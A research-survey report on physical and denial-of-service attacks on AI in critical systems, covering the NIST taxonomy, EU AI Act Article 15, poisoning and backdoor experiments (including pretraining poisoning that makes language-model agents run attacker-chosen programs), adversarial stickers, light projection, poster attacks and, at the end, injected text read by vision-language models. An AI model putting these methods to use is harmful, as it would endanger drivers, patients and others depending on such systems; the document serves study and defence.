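# Physical and denial-of-service attacks on AI in critical systems

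## How an AI system can be disrupted, and what counts as evidence

Physical and denial-of-service attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) are deliberate attempts to make an AI system give wrong answers or no answers. A physical attack acts through the material world, using an object, a signal, a hardware fault, the power supply or force. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack exhausts or cuts off a resource that a service needs, such as computing time or a network connection. A DoS attack that sends traffic from many machines is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The physical and DoS categories overlap. For example, cutting the power cable to a data centre is both kinds of attack.

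Such attacks matter most in critical systems, where a failure can injure people or halt a service they depend on. Examples include self-driving cars, medical devices, weapons and the software that monitors computer networks for intruders.

Parts of the problem are old. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the earliest work on deceptive inputs to 1988 and the first attacks on training data to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Research grew rapidly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool a neural network.

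### Where an attacker can act

An AI system in a car might recognise road signs from camera images. To build it, engineers collect photographs of signs and label each one correctly, for example as "stop" or "speed limit 50". During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model's answers on the labelled photographs are mostly right. The engineers then test the model on photographs they held back and install it in cars. There the model performs inference, which means it computes an answer for each new image, many times a second.

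Reading a sign is classification, which means picking one label from a fixed list. Other inference tasks include regression, which produces a number on a continuous scale, such as the distance to the sign, and detection, which finds where the sign is in the image. The task affects how hard the attack is. Vassilev and colleagues describe object detectors as harder to attack than image classifiers, because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many candidate boxes of different sizes.

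| Point of attack | What an attacker does there | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Inserts or relabels training photographs (poisoning) | A generally poor model, or a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
| Scene | Puts stickers on a sign | An adversarial example: an input altered on purpose so that the model misreads it |
| Sensor | Feeds the camera a false signal (spoofing) or drowns out the true one (jamming) | A false image, or no usable image |
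| Chip | Causes faults in the processor or memory, for instance by Rowhammer: flipping bits in one row of a memory chip by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows | Wrong answers or a crash |
| Power | Disturbs or cuts the supply | Faulty computation or a shutdown |
| Network | Floods or severs the connection to remote computers | Late or missing answers |
| Building | Damages the data centre that trains or runs the model | Loss of service for many users at once |

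Poisoned photographs and stickers work because the model learned its behaviour from examples. A flood of traffic or an explosion can disrupt any computer, and drones have already struck data centres. An AI system's dependence on the network and the data centre varies with where inference happens. A car that carries its own sign-reading model can keep reading signs without a connection, but a hospital that sends its scans to a remote model cannot use it to read them if the connection fails.

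### What attackers want and what they know

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The March 2025 edition is current, and the OECD's catalogue of AI policies still listed it in May 2026 (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026).

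Two of the goals concern disruption. An integrity attack makes a system give wrong outputs while it keeps running. An availability attack makes a system slow, useless or unreachable for its legitimate users. The taxonomy also covers theft of private information and, for systems that generate text or images, misuse. An attack that causes wrong outputs can also count as an availability attack. If poisoned photographs make the sign reader wrong about nearly every sign, NIST's scheme counts this as an availability attack, even though the camera is still running, because nobody can use the result.

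Attacks vary a lot in what the attacker must control. To exploit a backdoor in the sign reader, the attacker must first plant photographs that contain the trigger, then put the trigger on a real sign. An energy-latency attack requires only the ability to submit inputs. The attacker sends sponge examples, which are inputs chosen to make a model use as much time or energy as possible.

Knowledge varies too. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals, and can calculate how each pixel influences the output. The task then becomes an optimisation problem. Given an image *x* and a model *f*, find the smallest change *δ* that produces the chosen wrong label *t*:

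minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

Few real attackers know as much about a system as white-box tests assume. Researchers use these tests to examine the worst case, so a high success rate shows how vulnerable the system is under those conditions, not how often attacks will happen.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe inputs and outputs, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. A transfer attack requires almost no queries to the target. The attacker builds the attack against a model they hold, then uses it on one they cannot inspect. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories. Researchers evaded the email filter of the security company Proofpoint in roughly this way, by training a copycat model and using what they learned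 from it.

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that runs a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. They also use "physically realizable attacks" for adversarial examples that work in the real world, such as stickers and printed eyeglass frames, which is much narrower than "physical attack". This division of labour is sensible for a standards body, but it leaves a large gap for this report's purposes, because defences planned from their taxonomy alone will not account for floods, power cuts or damaged buildings.

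### What a wrong answer costs, and what a missing one costs

In intrusion detection, a wrong answer either lets an intruder through or raises a false alarm. If one in a thousand harmless connections triggers a false alarm, a network with a million such connections a day will have a thousand false alarms a day. If the system gives no answer, the network goes unmonitored, or legitimate users are cut off if the system blocks every connection it has not cleared.

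A wrong output from an AI system can make a moving car brake unnecessarily or fail to brake, and a person has very little time to correct it. Getting no output is almost as bad at high speed, because a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second.

A medical device that gives a wrong answer may deliver the wrong dose or miss a disease, and staff may blame the harm on the patient's illness. When software that reads scans gives no answer, the result is usually a delay, but a ventilator that stops working causes an emergency within minutes.

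A wrong answer from an AI system in a weapon can kill civilians or friendly troops, and in a surveillance system it can cast suspicion on an innocent person. If the system gives no answer, the operator lacks the information it was meant to provide, possibly at a moment the enemy has chosen.

Much therefore depends on whether a system has a safe state to fall back to. A factory robot can safely stop, and engineers call such a design fail-safe. A ventilator or an aircraft in flight can't safely stop, so its function has to continue on a backup, perhaps at lower quality (a fail-operational design). A car falls in between, because it can stop at the roadside but needs working perception for the seconds it takes to get there.

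If a system shuts down for safety whenever its inputs look suspicious, anyone who can make them look suspicious can shut it down, which turns an integrity attack into an availability attack. Accepting that risk is usually reasonable for one robot arm, but it may not be for traffic control. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples, a malfunction in a traffic control system could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances.

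### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when certain anomalies occur.

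High-risk systems must also withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The list omits denial of service, but the general wording on performance and faults plausibly covers some such attacks.

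*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of a changed output from natural ones, and Article 15 of the Act makes a similar distinction. Snow and stickers on a stop sign may make a camera fail in the same way, but snow is covered mainly by the article's paragraph on errors and faults, and stickers mainly by its paragraph on attackers.

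None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

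The reach of Article 15 is also narrower than "high-risk" suggests:

- Intrusion detection mostly falls outside. Components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components under the Act, and the European Commission gives the monitoring of an energy grid's network traffic as an example that is not high-risk. AI that adjusts traffic lights is.
- Cars fall under vehicle approval law. AI safety components in vehicles can count as high-risk, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains, but only certain provisions of the Act apply to them directly, and Article 15 is not among them. Its requirements can reach cars only through later vehicle rules.
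- Medical devices come under the duty directly if the AI is the device or a safety component of it, and an outside body must assess the device. Even here the Commission may limit Article 15 where medical device law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify such cases.
- Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt.

Article 15 generally applies directly to only one of the four fields, medical devices, from August 2028 and mainly for new designs. It also applies directly to some civilian surveillance, because remote biometric identification is on the Annex III list.

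### Kinds of evidence

Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no threshold for robustness and does not specify what would show that a system is robust. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) proposes sorting the checks by method (controls or testing) and by target (the data, the model, the processes or the final product).

An attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended effect, means little unless it is clear whether it refers to one frame, one model or the whole system. Suppose a car's camera takes 30 images of a sign as the car approaches, and stickers cause the model to misread the sign in 90% of them. If the car's software accepts any single correct reading, the attack works only when all 30 readings are wrong. The chance of that would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, if the images were independent. If the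 software goes by the majority of readings, the attack works almost every time. Real figures would differ because successive images resemble each other.

Laboratory experiments usually measure an attack's effect on a frame or a model. They are the best way to find out why an attack works, because the researcher can change one thing at a time. They are weak evidence about what happens on a road, where distances, angles and light vary. They can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because a new defence has usually been tested only against the attacks its inventors thought to try. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one team bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for each.

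A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given output, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It guarantees nothing outside those limits, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not cover a large sticker or a power cut. Common methods also certify only some inputs.

Testing the whole system requires attacking a complete product. Tests on commercial cars include the tracking software, the other sensors and anything else the manufacturer added, and attacks that seemed strong in bench tests often fail on these cars. But researchers can afford few products and few trials, and they often cannot tell why an attack failed. A software update may also change the result a month later.

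Intrusion detection researchers usually compromise by replaying recorded traffic through detectors, which gives every detector the same input and puts nobody's network at risk. But a recording does not show what an attacker would try next or how a live network would behave. Another problem is that researchers often alter the numerical summary of the traffic that the model receives, rather than the traffic itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which methods borrowed from image attacks produced examples that were infeasible under the constraints of real network data.

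Outsiders can rarely test weapons, so experts instead conduct feasibility studies to work out what an attacker would need to know, how close the attacker would have to get, and what could go wrong. These studies can expose unrealistic assumptions, but they cannot measure how often an attack would succeed. Their reliability also depends on how much the experts know about systems that are mostly secret.

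Incident records are the only direct evidence of what attackers do, and the attacks they record are often cruder than the research literature suggests. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 web page samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. Because the sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, it omits any page that fooled the detector completely. Incident records in general leave out attacks that nobody noticed and those that victims kept quiet about, and they rarely include the count of failed attempts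 needed to calculate a success rate.

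## Laboratory experiments on corrupted training

An attacker who poisons training data cannot set the model's parameters directly, and has to rely on the developer's own training run to turn the corrupt examples into a fault. This makes the attack an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

choose *P* to maximise *A*(*θ*(*P*))

where *θ*(*P*) is the *w* that minimises the sum of ℓ(*f*(*x*; *w*), *y*) over all examples (*x*, *y*) in *D* and *P*

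*D* is the clean data and *P* the poisoned examples, of which the attacker can add only a limited number. The model *f* with parameters *w* gives an answer to each input *x*, and the loss ℓ grows as that answer departs from the label *y*. The second line is ordinary training, in which the developer, who cannot tell *D* from *P*, looks for the parameters that fit both. In the first line, the attacker chooses the poisoned examples that lead to the most harmful model, with harm measured by *A*.

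In indiscriminate poisoning, *A* is the model's error on ordinary inputs, because the attacker wants the model to perform badly in general. In targeted poisoning, *A* counts errors on a few chosen inputs, such as photographs of one person. For a backdoor, *A* is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer, and the model must also stay accurate enough on ordinary inputs to pass its tests. The same formula covers poisoned medical text and poisoned records of normal network traffic.

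An exact solution would require a full training run for every candidate *P*, so most experimenters use a cruder method. They attach the wrong answer to examples that contain the trigger, train the model once, and test whether it has learned to associate the trigger with that answer.

### Lowering quality overall

Indiscriminate poisoning is the easiest kind to notice, because any test on clean data reveals it. It is harder to tell how much damage a given amount does. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share *ε* of the training text was corrupt. They compared the models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, each token (a word or piece of a word) was as hard to predict as a pick from 50 equally likely options.

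Simple theory predicts that the damage grows with *ε*², so a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the harm. This is because a well-trained model is near a minimum of its error, where small changes to the model barely raise the error. In the experiments, the damage instead followed a curve of the form *C*·*εᵃ*, with a non-integer exponent *a*. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is data in which rare examples carry much of the information. In their solvable model, such data pushes the exponent below two, so small doses do more harm than the simple theory predicts. Both *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so the dose needed to ruin a model is not fixed.

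### Stickers, sunglasses and a mug

The best-known backdoor experiment used road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a model and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on test images the company has never seen. They took 8,612 images of US traffic, pasted a small picture (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto copies of the stop signs, and labelled those copies as speed limits. The resulting models classified more than 90% of stop signs that had the picture as speed limits. On unaltered signs their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained model, so the customer would have had little reason for suspicion.

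Those stickers existed only in image files. In the only physical test, the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This one test shows that the attack can work on a real sign, but it is too little to estimate a success rate.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether later training on clean data would remove a backdoor, by retraining the last layers of a backdoored model on Swedish traffic signs. The retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of signs without the trigger and 61.6% of signs with it. When they amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger before retraining, the gap widened, with accuracy at 68.3% without the trigger and 45.1% with it. This was a weak test of the remedy, because those neurons were in earlier layers, which the retraining left unchanged.

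In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran the missing physical trials on face recognition models. They took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They trained three types of model on data in which a quarter of the photographs showed someone wearing the trigger object and were labelled with another person's name. Six of the objects fooled the models in 94% to 100% of test photographs, except that white tape fooled one model in 81%.

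Attacks using earrings worked only 58% to 85% of the time and also reduced accuracy on ordinary faces. When the researchers digitally moved the earring to the middle of the face, which face recognition models weight most heavily, the attack worked 99% of the time.

These attacks needed control of 15% to 25% of the training data, which would be hard for an attacker to get. But the attack also worked when the attacker supplied photographs for only 10 of the 75 people in the data and poisoned a quarter of those photographs. Success rates then ranged from 68% for white tape to 100% for sunglasses.

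Wenger and colleagues ran four published defences against the six effective objects:

| Defence | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small change that gives every input the same label | Flagged 60% of models with a dot-sticker backdoor, 30% with white tape, 10% with sunglasses, and none with tattoos or a bandana |
| Spectral Signatures | Training examples with unusual statistics inside the model | Found 41–45% of poisoned photographs; retraining without them lowered attack success by less than 2% |
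| Activation Clustering | Training examples that activate a separate group of neurons | Found 41–54% of poisoned photographs, but also flagged 58–74% of clean ones |
| STRIP | Inputs whose label stays the same when blended with other images | Found 11–41% of photographs with the trigger |

The first three of these methods rely on a backdoor leaving a distinctive trace. Backdoors triggered by an artificial pattern of pixels usually leave one, but a pair of sunglasses activates many of the same neurons as an ordinary face, and the sunglasses fade when STRIP blends the photograph with another. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still presents three of the four methods as common defences.

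A defence that searches for real objects does better, but not well enough to rely on. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tried to work out from a backdoored model which object triggers the backdoor. The correct object was among their method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

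More recent attacks target object detectors. *BadDet+* (2026) reviews attacks in which a particular T-shirt makes its wearer disappear from the detector's output, and others triggered by a basketball. It also cites evidence that artificial triggers carry over poorly to real traffic signs, which is a reason to interpret the Post-it note result cautiously. Wenger and colleagues, however, had found that digitally added sunglasses and bandanas worked as well in training as real ones, so how well artificial triggers carry over may depend on the task.

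Changes in light or viewing angle can also stop a physical trigger from working. To address this, *CIS-BA* (2025) replaces one particular garment with a more flexible "space trigger". It reports success rates above 98% with one trigger in difficult conditions and above 95% with several, though these rates are for the detector alone, not a complete car. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug, shown in training at many sizes, positions and angles so that the detector learns to react to it from varying distances.

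### The 250-document experiment

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page might therefore contribute to the training data. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this data, typically 0.1%, which for a large model is a great deal of text.

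In October 2025, a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

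To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
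| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400–500 |

The perplexity figures come from charts in Anthropic's account of the study. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, as was previously assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

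The number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data, and the clearest evidence is when the backdoor appeared. In the 600-million-parameter model, it appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the researchers halved or doubled the amount of clean text. They saw the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

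Dataset size also made little difference in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

A hundred times more clean data probably makes so little difference because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn what follows the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which offsets some of the dilution. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on how many separate training steps include poisoned examples. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same step, the attack needed more of them.

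The researchers did not show that 250 documents could teach a model a more harmful behaviour than producing gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure, or that the same number would be enough for models above 13 billion parameters. They put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not show that an outsider could get them there. They also did not show that the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Anthropic adds that the number of documents was never an attacker's main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

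### Getting poison in and keeping it there

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in training data. To avoid spamming real sites, they inserted comments into copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Of the pages they scanned, 3.4% had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and the usual language and quality filters let through 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that a posted comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of the pages scanned.

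At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, even though some require logins or have moderators.

Filtering therefore removes most poison by accident but can still let through enough for an attack to work. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it, which works better against the gibberish attack. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted, which look like ordinary text when written in good English.

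Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. A digital fingerprint can reveal that someone has changed a page since the developer first listed it, but not that the page was already poisoned. A poisoned comment on a reputable site also appears to come from a trustworthy source. An employee who can edit the training data may not have to get past these checks at all. None of these experiments measured how much poison a provenance check would catch.

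Later training on clean data has produced the most contradictory results. Souly and colleagues used it to reduce the success rate of their language-switching backdoor to nearly zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples reduced the success rate to below 30%. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that instruction training weakened it more in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained at 709 million.

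Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous backdoor. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When a request contained a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path, the agent could download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. After the clean training, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for models with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for those with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for those with 4 billion. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general tests and the clean one scored 58.3%, so these scores did not reveal the backdoor.

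Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if any try produced the command, so the 92.7% figure does not measure the risk in a single use. If the tries were independent, an 8% chance per try would be enough to reach 93%. The method is defensible because an agent in wide use would encounter the trigger many times.

The attack also took about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, it succeeded 1.4% of the time. So the finding that a few hundred documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish may not extend to harmful actions. Hu and colleagues also cite the 250-document study as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but the study did not find that.

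The poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, so a filter has little to detect. The researchers recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting what the agent may do. This makes sense because, whatever the trigger, the attack works only if the agent issues the harmful command. The researchers did not test either measure.

### When strangers share the training

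In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone owners train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. This protects privacy, but the server usually does not see the data and so cannot filter it, as *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) explains.

If the server takes a plain average, one dishonest participant can set the result to any value. Suppose *n* participants send changes *u*₁ to *uₙ*, and the last one wants the average to be *v*. It sends *n*·*v* minus the sum of everyone else's changes, which makes the average exactly *v*. In practice the attacker would have to estimate what the others will send, and a crude attempt would be noticeably large. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no weighted sum of the changes can tolerate even one participant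 who is free to send anything.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic less affected by extreme values, such as a type of median. It works best when the honest participants have similar data. Hospitals with different patients, for example, send different changes, and a small malicious change can go unnoticed among them. Some newer methods test each contribution on a clean set of examples, but somebody has to collect that set for the server, which may be difficult if the data were too private to share.

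Decentralised training can also split a language model itself among the participants, each of whom holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Because everyone holds a different part, their contributions aren't comparable and the server can't take a median of them. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, divided a model with 1 billion parameters into four parts and gave one of the middle parts to an attacker, who saw neither the training text nor the model's answers. The attacker prepared a corrupted version of that part in advance and gradually blended it in while the others trained the model on financial conversations.

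The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger word, compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. Its performance on the financial data hardly changed. Further safety training reduced the attack's success rate to about 60%, although it erased the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole corruption at once. Ersoy and colleagues tested no other defence and only this one small model. Their attacker had to know the original model and exactly which layers each participant held.

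A participant who wants to stall training can send corrupted intermediate results, and the errors spread through every later part of the model. *SENTINEL* (2026) checks the results that pass between participants. It achieved F1 scores above 90% against attacks meant to interrupt training. F1 combines the share of malicious participants caught with the share of flagged participants who were actually malicious. These results do not establish that the method would detect a slow, careful backdoor.

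Participants can also share the work of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by generating answers and learning from the better ones. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) had dishonest participants contribute poisoned answers to mathematics and coding problems, and reached attack success rates of up to 100% in as few as 50 rounds of training. They tested two defences, one that checks how probable each answer is according to the model and one that uses a second language model to judge it. Together the defences stopped every attack except one, in which dishonest participants sent correct answers that were much longer than necessary. An honest participant's model that learns from such answers stays accurate but uses more computing time on each reply.

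## Laboratory and track experiments on deceived cameras and sensors

An attacker who cannot reach the training data can still change the finished model's input. This is easy with an image file, because the attacker can adjust every pixel until the model gets the image wrong. A sticker on a road sign, however, has to work in most of the images a camera takes as it approaches, at different distances and in different light, even after printing has altered the sticker's colours. A pattern computed for a single image usually stops working when the camera moves.

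Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this by simulating many photographs of an object and optimising the average result. They called the method expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the altered surface pattern *x′* that does the following:

maximise the average, over conditions *g* drawn from *G*, of log *P*(*t* | *g*(*x′*)) − *λ*·*d*(*g*(*x′*), *g*(*x*))

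Here *x* is the object's original pattern. Each *g* is one way of photographing the object, with its own distance, angle, lighting and camera noise, and *G* is the range of conditions the attacker expects. *P*(*t* | *g*(*x′*)) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong label *t* in that simulated photograph. The second term penalises visible changes, where *d* measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same conditions and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

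Because the score uses a logarithm, raising the probability of the wrong label from 1% to 10% in a bad photograph adds 2.3 to the score, while raising it from 90% to 99% in a good one adds less than 0.1. The optimisation therefore concentrates on the conditions where the attack is weakest. The attacker draws a batch of random conditions, calculates how each point on the surface affects the model's answers, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats the process.

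Athalye and colleagues tested adversarial patterns on a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, using a standard image classifier whose internals they knew. In 100 photographs of each object, taken from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82% of the time and the baseball an espresso 59% of the time. It recognised the turtle correctly in only 2% of photographs and the baseball in 10%. In simulation, attacks on flat images had an average success rate of 96% and needed changes to each pixel about a hundred times smaller than attacks on 3D objects did. An attacker who wants a pattern to work from more viewpoints generally has to make it more visible.

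### Stickers, patches and posters

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described the best-known experiment on road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They used a similar objective, but confined the pattern to areas of the sign where it would pass for graffiti and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They optimised over both real and simulated photographs, because simulation can miss physical effects.

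Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). A classifier they had trained on US signs labelled all 15 photographs "Speed Limit 45", though its confidence was below 50% for four of them. They then filmed the sign from a car approaching from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). The classifier gave the wrong label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

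These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they were narrower than their fame suggests. The researchers knew the classifier's internals and cropped the sign out of every image by hand, but a car has to find the sign first. When they cropped less precisely, the classifier gave the label they intended in about 70% of images, though it still misread the sign in 90%.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the dispute over this work. In 2017, one group argued that physical adversarial examples would rarely survive realistic changes of view. The printed turtle and the stop sign answered that objection, but the same group then tested the stop-sign attack on object detectors instead of classifiers. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the attack failed. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported an improved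 version that fooled a detector called YOLO.

Later attackers mostly stopped defacing real signs. Some put a sticker on the camera lens instead, as in *Adversarial camera stickers*. This leaves the sign untouched but requires access to the camera. Others projected light onto the sign. In *SLAP* (2021), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues used a computed pattern on stop signs and achieved success rates of up to 99% at various distances and angles, but only when the surroundings were not bright. The attacker can switch the projection off afterwards, leaving no trace on the sign.

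Printed patches can also make a detector report a sign that isn't there, such as a stop sign where a person sees a poster or a T-shirt. Early versions were computed pixel by pixel and tended to work only on the model used to design them. Ma, Wang and colleagues retested one such patch in simulation for *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The patch fooled the detector it was designed on in 98.6% of cases, but seven others in only 0.5% to 20.4%. Outdoors it worked only within about 15 metres.

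Ma and colleagues used a text-to-image generator instead of designing images pixel by pixel. Their method, DiffSign, steers the generator towards pictures that a detector identifies as a chosen sign. It also uses a score that rewards pictures for matching the written description of the disguise, such as a ghost, and discourages the generator from simply drawing a sign with "STOP" on it.

Researchers printed the patterns as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. Averaged over all conditions, the detector detected the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. Posters imitating a 5 km/h speed limit worked in at least 96.6% of frames by day and by night. Posters imitating a stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, when the camera captured less of the pattern.

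On a sunny day, a stop-sign poster designed against one detector also fooled six others in 64% to 100% of frames. Ma and colleagues say they do not fully understand why. One clue is that people and models appear to recognise signs differently. When the researchers removed the word from a generated stop sign, only 19% of people still recognised it, while the detector did so in 82% of images. The detector relied more on shape and colour, which a picture of something else can imitate.

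The posters' disguise is less impressive than their success rates. Of 121 people, 21% took the posters for real signs, which an attacker would want to avoid, and only 41% thought such images were likely to appear in daily life, so a passer-by might well notice one. The posters also fooled the sign readers of two production cars. A later section covers tests of that kind.

Defences did poorly. Strongly compressing or blurring the camera image stopped some attacks but not others. Tests of three programs that look for suspicious patches showed how hard it is to remove the posters without removing real signs. NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but gave almost no defence, as the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. With SAC, the attack succeeded 58% of the time.

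A fourth defence, ContraNet, compares the detector's label with the meaning of the image. It caught posters without text but missed some with text, even text that people could not read. An attacker could therefore evade it by adding letters. Ma and colleagues recommend training sign detectors to rely more on a sign's text, so that a poster would have to include the real word, which would reveal the attack to people.

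### Written instructions in the scene

A vision-language model takes in images and words and answers in words, so it can both read a sign and follow an instruction. *CHAI* (2025) describes an attack on drones and cars controlled by these models. The attacker places readable text where the camera will see it, and the attack works if the model treats the text as a command rather than as part of the scenery.

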